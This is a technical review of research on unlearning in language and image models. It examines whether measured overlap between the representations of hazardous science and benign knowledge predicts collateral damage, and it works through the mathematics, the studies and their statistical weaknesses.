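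The same thing happens in more dimensions if the activations for two kinds of text vary within the same region of activation space but differ in which directions they vary along most. If both varied within the same 100 dimensions and their leading directions were unrelated, the median angle would be about 83 degrees with two directions, 45 with 50, and 0 with all 100. With 50 directions, about 17 angles would be below 30 degrees, 8 between 30 and 45, and 25 above 45. Mohanty and colleagues found about 18, 12 and 20. Their curve starts much lower than the one in this example, however, so the leading directions of toxic and safe comments must be partly aligned. The fall to 37 degrees may occur mainly because the two kinds of comment share a set of directions but differ in how much their activations vary along each.

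An informal experiment with Llama 3 8B used far larger subspaces. The experimenter pooled a text's activations from all layers and found their main directions, then confined the model to the first $n$ of these and looked for the smallest $n$ at which it predicted the text as well as before. One text needed 1,886 of the 4,096 directions. Across four texts, the overlap between these subspaces matched the value for random subspaces to within about 1%, which led the experimenter to suggest that each text has its own, nearly random subspace.

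With subspaces this large, even a substantial overlap among the most important directions would barely change the total squared cosine, which is about 868 for two random 1,886-dimensional subspaces. The overlap in Mohanty and colleagues' 50 directions is equivalent to at most about 27 fully shared directions, and adding these would raise the total by less than 1%. A larger run of the same experiment also provides evidence against randomness. Across roughly 1,300 model-generated texts, some directions belonged to nearly every text's subspace and others to only about half of them, whereas in random subspaces every direction would have belonged to nearly the same share. Most of the texts were maths problems, so they could not show whether biology and history use different directions.

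### Dangerous and ordinary science

The closest thing to a direct subspace comparison for hazardous science is Das and Roy's, with overlap scores of 0.19 to 0.32. Most of the other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation $h$ from a long list of features, with only a few active at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i(h)\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a_i(h)$ is its strength (usually zero), and $b$ is a constant. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If the same features are active on both dangerous and benign texts, the model's representations of the two overlap.

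Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, describe one such feature in detail. Feature 9163, at layer 9 of the 18-layer model gemma-2b-it, responds to evolution, natural selection and mutation, and helps the model answer a WMDP question about drug resistance in bats. The researchers ran the model on WMDP's biology material and ordinary web pages, using 176,000 tokens (pieces of text) from each. The feature was active on both. Its activation peaked at 10.88 on the WMDP text and at 2.6 on harmless web text about adaptation and survival.

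Choosing features by their labels leads to equally general ones. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) searched the labelled features at layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity", and took the top 20 for each as features to suppress. Their labels include cellular functions, genetics and encryption. A search for "Biology" would return general biology features even if the model also had narrower, more dangerous ones, so this result doesn't show that those are missing.

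A stricter approach is to filter out features that are common in benign text. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) did this at layer 7 of gemma-2-2b. It discarded features that were active on more than a tiny share of WMDP's benign biology text, with 0.01% as an example threshold, and ranked the rest by their activity on the hazardous text. Some features remained, so the two sets of text do not activate exactly the same ones. But the remaining features look separate because they were selected that way, and the filter does not measure how much of the model's hazardous knowledge lies in the discarded features.

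In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) give the most direct comparison. They drew both sets from abstracts of biomedical papers, with expert-level virology as the target and general biology as the benign set. They sorted features into those much more active on the target, much more active on the benign set, or frequent in both. The table lists some labels for the top features in each group.

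| Group | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Viral infections in mammals, immune response, yellow fever | Infections, vaccines, the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Benign | The brain, clinical research, chemical catalysts | Bones and surgery, scientific citations, health statistics |
| Shared | Programming terms, family relationships, food packaging | Legal references, code structure, tumour progression |

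Earlier layers (20 and 22 in Llama, 10 and 12 in Gemma) showed a similar pattern. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that the model separates harmful from benign concepts, and that the shared features are mostly about formatting. The data support the narrower claim that virology activates some features that the rest of biology rarely activates. Vaccines, immunity and yellow fever are ordinary medical school topics. A comparison of dangerous virology with ordinary virology might find far more shared features.

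The method also limits which shared features could appear. The shared group contains the features most frequent in both sets, and these tend to be active on almost any text. A feature for proteins or cell membranes could be active on a moderate number of passages in both sets and never reach the top ten. The feature labels are also unreliable. In Gemma, one target feature labelled as flowers is also active on passages about viral genome replication, and another labelled as financial crises is active on reports of poisonings and terrorist attacks.

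When Ashuach and colleagues trained Llama to suppress the target features, its accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, while its accuracy on high-school and college biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. So the suppressed features were not essential for general biology. A virology test would have been more informative, because earlier results for RMU showed that virology accuracy can fall sharply while college biology accuracy barely changes.

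In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested cybersecurity knowledge at six layers of the 26-layer model gemma-2-2b-it. At each layer, they altered the features that were most frequent on WMDP's hazardous text while the model answered WMDP questions. Accuracy fell most at layer 3 and progressively less in deeper layers. This doesn't necessarily mean that dangerous knowledge is most separate at layer 3, because a change there passes through every later layer, and a large enough disturbance could lower accuracy by itself. One of the altered features has a label about cyber threats and security issues, which covers defending a network as much as attacking one.

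*Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) measures feature sharing by Jaccard overlap, the number of features active on both the forget and retain sets divided by the number active on either. It does this for facts about individual authors rather than hazardous science. If the forget set activates 40 features, the retain set 60, and 20 are common to both, the overlap is 20/80, or 0.25. The paper treats a high overlap as a warning that suppressing the features will damage retained knowledge. The overlap also depends on how many features the autoencoder has. A small autoencoder might have one feature for viruses, while a larger one might have separate features for vaccines and for viral replication. The larger one would then give a lower overlap for the same language model.

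Another problem, which *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) calls energy bias, affects principal angles as well as sparse autoencoders. Methods that reconstruct activations favor whatever varies most, which is usually background such as grammar, style and question format. Zehavi and colleagues tested this with facts about invented authors in a Qwen model, four layers before the output. They found the three strongest directions in the background text, removed them from the forget-set activations, and measured the three strongest directions in what remained. The background directions had about 329 times as much energy (total squared size). At that ratio, capturing an extra 1% of the background energy improves the reconstruction more than three times as much as capturing all the energy in the three remaining directions. Some of the target knowledge may lie along the background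 directions, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, a subspace that explains most of the variance in a dangerous text may contain very little of what makes the text dangerous.

### Vocabulary, format and what the model relies on

Two texts can share directions because they share words or format. Farrell and colleagues found that the format of WMDP questions reveals some of the answers. The longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. Gemma-2b-it answered 172 questions correctly in every ordering of the options, and it still answered 39 of them correctly in every ordering when they removed the question itself. Activations on WMDP questions must therefore partly reflect how the model handles multiple-choice tests, and activations on any benign multiple-choice test would share those directions. A comparison with a harmless test on an unrelated subject would show how much of the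 overlap comes from format. Vocabulary is harder to control for, because texts on dangerous and benign virology need the same terms.

High activity along a direction also doesn't prove that the model relies on it. When Farrell and colleagues set feature 9163 to zero on the question about bats, the model still gave the correct answer with a probability above 0.99. The answer changed only when they pushed the feature to around −18 or −20, far below its normal range, which includes no negative values. The model may hold the same information in other features, or it may not need this feature for that question.

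Even the effect of a strong push is ambiguous. Farrell and colleagues repeated the intervention on many questions, but whenever the chosen features were active, they pushed along unrelated feature directions instead. In gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge than pushing along the original directions. In gemma-2b-it, it removed just as much, so the answers that model lost are not evidence that the original directions held the knowledge.

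Comparing several pairs of texts within one model also cannot show what overlap causes. Pairs that overlap more usually differ from other pairs in subject, style and difficulty too, and any of these could make one pair harder to separate than another. Wybitul and colleagues point out that earlier studies of entanglement always kept the model fixed and varied the data or the removal method. To isolate the effect of overlap, researchers have to keep the data and the removal method the same and change the model.

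## Does measured overlap predict collateral damage?

Overlap predicts fairly well which benign knowledge a removal will damage, but it predicts the amount of damage poorly. Some relation is expected because erasing a direction from a model's activations also erases any part of benign text's activations that lies along it. The amount of damage depends on how benign activity is spread over the shared directions, whether the model relies on that activity, and how the removal method works. Reported correlations between overlap and damage range from slightly below zero to a perfect 1, although the perfect ones rest on only three to five cases each.

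### How much benign activity a removal erases

The simplest removal is a projection. Let the columns of $Q_F$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the forget subspace, and let $P = Q_F Q_F^{\top}$ be the projector onto it. The removal replaces every activation $x$ with $x - Px$. If the benign activations have mean zero and covariance $C_R$, they lose an average squared length of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Px\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[x^{\top}Q_F Q_F^{\top}x\right] = \operatorname{tr}(Q_F^{\top} C_R\, Q_F).$$

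Dividing by their total variance gives the share of benign activity lost, which is the weighted measure from earlier with the two sets exchanged:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(Q_F^{\top} C_R\, Q_F)}{\operatorname{tr}(C_R)} .$$

The overlap score contains no variances, so comparing the two takes an assumption. Suppose the benign activations vary equally along each of the $k_R$ directions of their subspace, with basis $Q_R$. Then $C_R$ is a multiple of $Q_R Q_R^{\top}$, and

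$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\|Q_F^{\top}Q_R\|_F^2}{k_R} = \frac{1}{k_R}\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i .$$

The overlap score divides the same sum by the smaller of the two dimensions. If variance is spread evenly, the score therefore equals the fraction of benign activity that erasure removes when the benign subspace is no larger than the hazardous one. When the benign subspace is larger, the two numbers can differ greatly. In the earlier example of a 5-dimensional hazardous subspace inside a 500-dimensional benign one, the overlap score is 1, but erasing the hazardous subspace removes only 1% of the benign activity.

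Uneven variance matters just as much. The two planes used earlier to illustrate principal angles share one direction and otherwise meet at 60 degrees, which gives an overlap score of 0.625. If a fraction $w$ of the benign variance lies along the shared direction, erasing the forget plane removes all of that fraction and $\cos^2 60° = \tfrac14$ of the rest, or $w + (1-w)/4$ in total. This loss matches the overlap score when the variance is even, but it rises to 0.925 if 90% of the variance lies along the shared direction and falls to 0.325 if only 10% does.

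### Lost activity and lost ability

Even the exact share of lost activity may be a poor predictor of lost ability. Suppose a later layer extracts a benign fact from the activation $x$ by computing the inner product $b\cdot x$ with a weight vector $b$. The projection changes this value by $(Pb)\cdot x$. If $b$ is perpendicular to the forget subspace, then $Pb = 0$ and the value doesn't change, however much activity the projection removes.

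Suppose 99% of the variance in benign activations lies along a coordinate that tracks formatting, and the other 1% lies along a coordinate whose sign gives the answer to a question. Erasing the formatting coordinate removes nearly all the variance but leaves the answers intact. Erasing the second coordinate removes all the answers, even though it holds only 1% of the variance. A model may also store the same information in several places, so erasing one copy may not remove the answer.

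Projecting out the forget subspace can also damage readings that don't depend on it. Most language models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next layer reads it. If a projection removes 84% of an activation's squared length, the remainder reaches the next layer 2.5 times as strong as it would have without the projection.

### Removal by training

Most unlearning methods train the model's weights rather than projecting anything out. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses this for gradient ascent in linear regression, where the model predicts $w\cdot x$. A step that makes the model worse at a deleted example $x_f$ moves $w$ along $x_f$, which changes the prediction for a retained example $x_q$ in proportion to $x_f\cdot x_q$. If the model fitted $x_q$ exactly beforehand, its squared error there rises in proportion to $(x_f\cdot x_q)^2$. For examples of equal length,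 this rise is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is the quantity the overlap score averages over directions. The paper measures harm against a model retrained without the deleted example, and its result also depends on the alignment of the two examples.

More overlap doesn't always mean more damage. Related research studies catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do an old task while learning a new one. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) derives an upper limit on forgetting that grows with the overlap between the tasks, measured by the cosines of the principal angles between them. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) objects that two tasks with complete overlap and a common solution cause no forgetting, because learning the second also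 teaches the first. It also argues that all the principal angles matter, while the earlier analysis relied on the smallest.

When each task has one example and the two examples are at an angle $\theta$ to each other, training on the second task raises the error on the first in proportion to $\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta$. The increase is zero at 0 and 90 degrees and highest at 45. Gradient ascent pushes the model towards wrong answers on the forget set, so the increase is instead proportional to $\cos^2\theta$, which is highest at 0 degrees. A strong overlap can therefore help or harm, depending on whether the two sets of training examples push the model the same way along the directions they share.

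Overlap in gradients can predict forgetting well in simple networks. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) uses a matrix that compares the gradients of examples from two tasks. Across ten pairs of handwritten-digit tasks, the size of this matrix had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the amount of forgetting. A rank correlation measures how closely two quantities put the pairs in the same order. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correlation was only 0.36.

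The paper also tracked the directions most vulnerable to forgetting while the network learned four more tasks. These directions turned by an average of 26 degrees on digits and 34 on photographs, and a few turned by more than 80. An overlap measured before a removal may therefore become out of date during the removal.

### Side effects between behaviours

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested the overlap score directly, but on behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy rather than knowledge. Their main dataset has 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyrighted, sexual, deceptive, and against policy. They gave each request twice to six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse, and subtracted one last-token activation from the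 other. They defined each category's subspace in a model by the two main directions of these differences.

Every difference also contains a signal for the word the model is about to write, REFUSE or COMPLY, which could make any two categories look alike. Sharma and colleagues therefore found the two directions that best tracked the model's preference between these words, measured as the difference between their log-probabilities, and removed them before measuring overlap. For the intervention, they projected out a category's original subspace, including the output signal, and measured how much the preference changed on new requests from each category. A change of 4 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 55. The table gives averages over the last 12 layers.

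| Model | Overlap, before → after removing the output signal | Effect on the same category | Average effect on other categories | Correlation of overlap with side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.833 → 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.246 → 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.301 → 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.21 |

The paper attributes the high original overlap to the shared output signal, but this explanation fits only Llama. In the other two models, the average overlap was slightly higher without the signal.

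Side effects were almost as large as intended effects in all three models, while random two-dimensional subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times smaller than the intended ones. But overlap explains little of the size of the side effects. Llama's overlap was 2.5 times Gemma's, yet its side effects were slightly smaller relative to its intended effects. Within models, overlap accounts for about 18% of the variation in side effects in Llama, 3% in Gemma and 5% in Mistral. Each correlation uses 240 points, but these come from 20 ordered pairs of categories at 12 neighbouring layers, so they are far from independent.

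Results were similarly mixed in larger models. The correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different trend. Sharma and colleagues conclude that overlap shows which pairs can affect each other but does not reliably predict how large the effect will be.

Part of the correlation may come from output signal that Sharma and colleagues did not remove. In Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.54 after they removed one output direction, 0.43 after two, 0.32 after three and 0.02 after four. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.23 to −0.04. Removing more directions could also have discarded real structure, so these drops don't prove that leftover output signal contributed to the correlation.

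Sharma and colleagues repeated the test on eight categories of requests from existing collections of harmful prompts, and the results cast doubt on even the weaker conclusion. In Gemma-2-9B, at the eighth layer from the output, the subspaces for "illegal goods" and "illegal" had the highest overlap of any pair, 0.68, but projecting out the "illegal goods" subspace moved the preference on "illegal" requests by only 0.14. The subspaces for sexual content and disinformation had an overlap of only 0.02, yet projecting out the sexual-content subspace moved the preference on disinformation requests by 3.74. Projecting out the disinformation subspace moved the preference on sexual-content requests by 0.58.

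Across all 56 ordered pairs in these results, the correlation between overlap and the size of the side effect is about −0.2. About 99% of the variation in size comes from the choice of subspace to project out, and only 1% from the category of the requests. For instance, projecting out the sexual-content subspace moved the preference by 3.74 to 4.01 on all seven other categories. This looks more like damage to a refusal signal shared by all the categories than leakage between neighbouring ones.

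The overlap score is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted the asymmetry. The share of lost activity can differ by direction because it depends on the variance of only one set. Sharma and colleagues propose another explanation, the angle between a category's subspace and the output directions. In the smaller models, subspaces at smaller angles to the output directions mostly had larger effects. The results for the larger models, in their appendix, are inconsistent. In one analysis, larger angles are associated with stronger effects, but in another, the strongest effects occur at high overlap and small angles.

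The intervention's selectivity also depended on the dimension of the subspaces. In Gemma-2-9B, the average side effect was 57% of the intended effect with one direction per category, 88% with two and 121% with three. The intervention was therefore most selective with one direction, even though the paper describes the overlap in that setting as high.

### Forecasting damage from the texts

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to forecast the collateral damage from removing knowledge before removing any. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They then removed each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with three methods: gradient ascent, NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting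 a text.

Damage was smaller on text less closely related to the forget set. Gradient ascent multiplied Llama's perplexity by an average of 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 on other topics. Every combination of model and method showed the same order, but the size of the increases varied. On the forget set, NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity by only 5 to 65%, while gradient ascent multiplied Qwen's by nearly 13.

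Perplexity exaggerated some of the differences in ability. Su and colleagues gave Llama a multiple-choice quiz on the passages before and after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget sets, 3.6 points on other passages about the same topic, and 2.9 points on passages about other topics. Judged by the quiz, the model lost nearly as much unrelated knowledge as adjacent knowledge, and it kept most of the target knowledge.

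For the forecasts, Su and colleagues defined a damage ratio for each pair of a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$:

$$\rho = \frac{\log\left(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)} .$$

A ratio of 0 means no damage to the evaluation set, and 1 means as much damage as to the forget set. Llama's averages under gradient ascent give a ratio of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. Three kinds of regression model were trained to predict the ratio from 80 features of the two sets. They were tested by cross-validation, which left out the forget sets of one topic at a time, and then on a topic kept out of the whole procedure. The table gives the best $R^2$ of the three models, which is the share of variation in damage that the model predicts.

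| Removal method | Llama: cross-validation | Llama: new topic | Qwen: cross-validation | Qwen: new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

These are good forecasts, although choosing the best regression model after seeing the results inflates their scores. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three regression models' scores on the new topic ranged from 0.26 to 0.75.

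The paper also gives two rank correlations between predicted and actual damage for gradient ascent that are hard to reconcile. One reaches 0.93 in cross-validation. The other, for Llama with the full set of features, is 0.54 under what the paper describes as the same procedure. UNDIAL has a similar gap, between at least 0.86 and 0.59. The $R^2$ of 0.82 for Llama implies an ordinary correlation of at least 0.90, so the higher figure fits the other results better. The lower figures might be averages of correlations within smaller groups, which would leave out the large differences between groups, but the paper doesn't explain them.

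The lower figures come from a useful comparison, which should hold up if the correlations being compared were calculated the same way. Su and colleagues gave the regression models only the features describing how the centres of the two sets relate. The correlation was 0.43 with these features alone and 0.54 with all features for gradient ascent, 0.35 and 0.56 for NPO, and 0.60 and 0.59 for UNDIAL. The distance between the centres thus provides much of the predictive information, but for gradient ascent and NPO, other features add to it, including the length of the forget-set passages.

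Su and colleagues took their features from the texts and from MiniLM, a small separate model that turns text into vectors, and none from the target model's activations. Their results therefore concern entanglement in the text. They show that damage rises with similarity of subject matter, but not whether measuring the target model's own subspaces would predict that damage better.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) offers some evidence that overlap in representations predicts collateral damage. It compared a model's answers before and after unlearning by the word sequences they shared. Answers to retained examples changed more when those examples were closer to the forget set in representation space. The paper therefore protects the nearest benign examples by sampling them more often during unlearning, which requires ranking examples by risk but not predicting the exact damage.

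### Memorisation as a second cause

The link between entanglement and difficult unlearning goes back to work on image classifiers. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) measured entanglement just before a network's output layer. Their score is twice the variance entanglement score described earlier. For each image collection, they built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement. On CIFAR-10, the scores for these levels averaged about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

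They judged each removal by comparing the unlearned model's accuracy with that of a model retrained without the forget set. If $a_F$, $a_R$ and $a_T$ are the absolute differences in accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, the score is

$$(1-a_F)(1-a_R)(1-a_T).$$

Differences of 5, 2 and 3 percentage points give a score of about 0.90. Every method did worse at high entanglement than at low, and methods that train the model to mislabel forgotten images did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when a forgotten image and a retained one lie close together, training the model to mislabel one also changes its answer for the other.

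The score combines damage to retained images with failure to forget, so it doesn't isolate collateral damage. Zhao and colleagues also sorted images by distance from the average activation to choose their forget sets, so the highly entangled sets contained different images from the others. Those images may also have differed in how typical or how well memorised they were.

The second factor was memorisation. An image's memorisation score is the model's chance of labelling it correctly when trained with it, minus the chance when trained without it. Most methods removed low-scoring images more easily, since a model that barely depends on an image already resembles one trained without it.

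Memorisation may determine which knowledge unlearning damages, as well as which knowledge is hard to remove. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) found that unlearning one set of training examples made a language model forget similar training examples too, but had no significant effect on similar examples that were never in the training data. If memorisation does determine the damage, overlap alone would overstate the risk to benign knowledge that a model has learned from many sources without memorising any one text.

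The arrangement of the training text also affects how selectively a model can unlearn. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models facts about invented people and found that those facts were much harder to unlearn selectively when the same passage also contained facts to keep.

### When the relation changes sign

Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied how entanglement affects leakage rather than collateral damage. They measured how often a model still gave supposedly forgotten facts about Harry Potter or US senators. Their entanglement score comes from a graph that links people, places and things that appear together in source texts. Each one named in a prompt adds 1 to the score if it belongs to a set of central figures, 0.85 if it is one link away from them, 0.72 if two links away, and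 so on.

Across four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, prompts with higher scores got more correct answers before unlearning, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33 after unlearning with a method that trains the model to continue prompts about the target with generic text. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs made them negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, in all eight combinations of model and subject. Shah and colleagues argue that the generic-text method hides answers but leaves the connections between facts intact, whereas gradient ascent repeatedly disturbs the parameters that well-connected facts share.

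They also rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score while asking for the same fact, for example by replacing a pronoun with a name. Raising the score increased correct answers from 11% to 69% after the generic-text method but reduced them from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. They call this evidence of cause and effect. But a named character is an extra clue, and gradient ascent had trained the model on text full of such names, so the rewrites changed more than the entanglement.

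The starting points don't fit a negative correlation very well either. After gradient ascent and before any rewriting, the model answered 37% of the high-scoring prompts correctly and only 13% of the low-scoring ones. Even so, the reversal across all eight combinations is a good reason not to assume that one measure of entanglement means the same thing for every removal method.

### A lower bound in image generators

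Correlations don't show whether a better method could avoid the damage altogether. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no method can, at least for image generators. For each concept, such as "horse", they take the activations of all prompts that produce a picture of it. The concept's region is every point within a distance $\rho$ of those activations. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target concept's region, by volume, that also lies inside some other concept's region.

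Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest chance, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. Let $\gamma$ be the average distance by which the edit moves the activations of prompts for other concepts. The theorem states that

$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

If $\kappa$ is above zero, perfect erasure with no effect on other concepts is impossible. The proof assumes smoothness, displacement and coverage. Smoothness means that moving an activation by a distance $\delta$ changes the chance of drawing a concept by at most $L\delta$. Displacement means that a successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by at least some minimum distance. Coverage means that a random prompt for another concept lands in the overlap with probability at least $\kappa$.

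Given a prompt in the target's region, the model used to draw the target with certainty and now does so with probability at most $\varepsilon$. By smoothness, the prompt's activation must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. At least a fraction $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts land in the overlap, so their activations move at least that far too. The average distance moved across prompts for other concepts is therefore at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$.

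The weak point is coverage, which the paper states only in the proof. The coefficient measures how much of the target's region overlaps with other concepts, but the argument depends on how many of the other concepts' prompts land in that overlap. The estimate for "dog" is 0.89, based on overlap with five neighbours, while the paper's main vocabulary contains 64 other concepts. If only those five overlap with "dog", at most 5/64 of the prompts, or 8%, can land in the overlap, and the bound would be less than a tenth as strong as the formula suggests.

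The smoothness assumption also creates a difficulty for the theorem. If a prompt for a donkey produced exactly the same activation as a prompt for a horse, the assumption would require the model to draw a horse equally often for both, so losing the donkey prompt would hardly count as collateral damage. The theorem is most relevant to activations that are close to the target's but not identical, and for those the proof relies on a looser continuity argument.

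Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They estimated $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept. The estimate is the fraction of the target concept's activations that are closer to at least one activation from a neighbouring concept than two target activations typically are to each other. The table shows the results for STEREO, a method designed for thorough erasure. Preservation is a classifier's accuracy at recognising neighbouring concepts after the edit, as a percentage of its accuracy before.

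| Target | Estimated $\kappa$ | Average movement of neighbours' activations | Preservation of neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 75.9 | 32.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 234.2 | 27.6 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 233.4 | 14.7 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 240.9 | 13.8 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 257.0 | 1.8 |

Activations move roughly in proportion to $\kappa$, as the formula would suggest for a method near the bound, but preservation does not fall in proportion to movement. From castle to cat, movement triples and preservation falls by only 4 points, while from cat to dog, movement rises by a tenth and preservation falls by 26 points. The theorem limits only movement, which was a poor guide to lost ability here.

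The choice of neighbours probably explains part of the pattern. Dog's five neighbours (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are all dogs, so a method that erased dogs completely should score near zero on them, and it seems odd to call this collateral damage. Castle's neighbours include palaces and cathedrals, which a user might well want to keep. In biology too, whether losing some piece of virology counts as damage depends on where someone has drawn the line between the forget set and the retain set.

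Five further targets, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.83, gave a weaker trend. Average preservation over four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%, and the paper reports no statistically significant correlation for any single method. The estimates also vary with the generation step and the model. Castle's coefficient was 0.27 halfway through the 50 steps of generating an image, 0.77 at step 10, and 0.72 in SDXL, a larger model.

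In most of these tests, the removal method mattered much more than the target's entanglement. Averaged over the original five targets, preservation ranged from 18% for STEREO to 89% for UCE, which edits the weights with a formula. UCE erased targets less reliably, and no method averaged above both 90% erasure and 80% preservation. This is consistent with an unavoidable trade-off, but it could also reflect the limits of these 13 methods.

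### What the comparisons held fixed

The main studies measured different kinds of entanglement and different kinds of damage, but their designs have a lot in common.

| Study | Entanglement measured in | What varied within a model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Activations | The pair of behaviours | Change in preference for refusing |
| Su and colleagues | Text | The forget and evaluation sets | Perplexity |
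| Zhao and colleagues | Activations | The forget set | Difference from a retrained model |
| Shah and colleagues | Text | The prompt | Recall of forgotten facts |
| Wang and colleagues | Activations | The target concept | Movement of activations, recognition of neighbours |

In each case, the main comparison kept the model and the removal method fixed and varied the knowledge being removed. This is useful for forecasting, where a developer has one model and wants to know which removals are risky. It is less useful for identifying causes, because the more entangled cases could also differ in passage length, memorisation, the number of names in a prompt, or how many of the neighbours were examples of the target. Wybitul and colleagues varied the entanglement itself.

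## Experiments that change the entanglement

Training a language model to keep biology apart from its other knowledge lets researchers remove the biology later with less damage to the rest. Wybitul and colleagues showed this with six small models that had the same architecture and training data. Tang and Khanna instead reshaped existing models before unlearning and also got better results. These experiments make it likely that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage. But both interventions seem to have weakened the target knowledge before unlearning began, which could explain part of the benefit.

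### Why correlations are not enough

Forget sets that overlap more with the retain set also tend to differ in other ways. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the most entangled facts were also the best known before unlearning, so familiarity could explain part of any effect attributed to entanglement. Zhao and colleagues left the interaction between entanglement and memorisation to future work.

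Controlled tests have already cast doubt on a similar intuition about unlearning, that the best way to remove a fact from a model is to change the parameters that store it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, describes experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions worked equally well. *LACUNA* (2026) also cites evidence against a causal link, but points out that nobody knew which parameters held the facts. The methods for finding them may have picked the wrong ones.

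### How selective gradient masking works

Wybitul and colleagues controlled entanglement during training with selective gradient masking, a method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). The method confines a chosen subject to a small part of the network, which a developer can then delete. Wybitul and colleagues used it only to separate biology from everything else, and did not delete that part.

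Their models have 254 million parameters in 16 layers and were trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled the articles. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget domain. Articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment were the adjacent domain, and all other articles were the retain domain.

Each layer contains 32 attention heads and a block of 4,096 hidden units that processes each token separately. The method reserves one head and 64 hidden units per layer for biology. That comes to about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model. Leaving out constant terms, the output of the hidden units splits into a reserved part and the rest:

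$$\phi(xV_b)\,W_b + \phi(xV_o)\,W_o .$$

Here $x$ is the incoming activation, the matrices $V$ determine how strongly each unit responds to it, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the matrices $W$ determine what the units add to the activation. The subscript $b$ marks the parameters reserved for biology, and $o$ marks the others. The attention heads are split in the same way. Training treats three groups of text differently.

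| Text | Forward pass (prediction) | Backward pass (learning) | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biology | Ordinary | Gradients of the other parameters set to zero | Reserved only |
| A random 10% of the remaining text | Reserved parameters set to zero | Ordinary | Others only |
| The other 90% | Ordinary | Ordinary | All |

On a biology article, the whole network makes the prediction, but training updates only the reserved parameters. On the random 10%, the network predicts text about history or sport without its reserved part. The reserved parameters receive no gradient from these articles, because the gradient for $W_b$ is proportional to the output of the reserved units, which is zero, and the gradient for $V_b$ passes through $W_b$, which is also zero.

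An earlier method, gradient routing, blocked gradients at the activations instead of the parameters. Shilov and colleagues explain that this also disturbs learning in the remaining parameters, because the error signal cannot pass through the blocked activations. Gradient routing also lets text from the forget domain change some parameters outside the reserved part.

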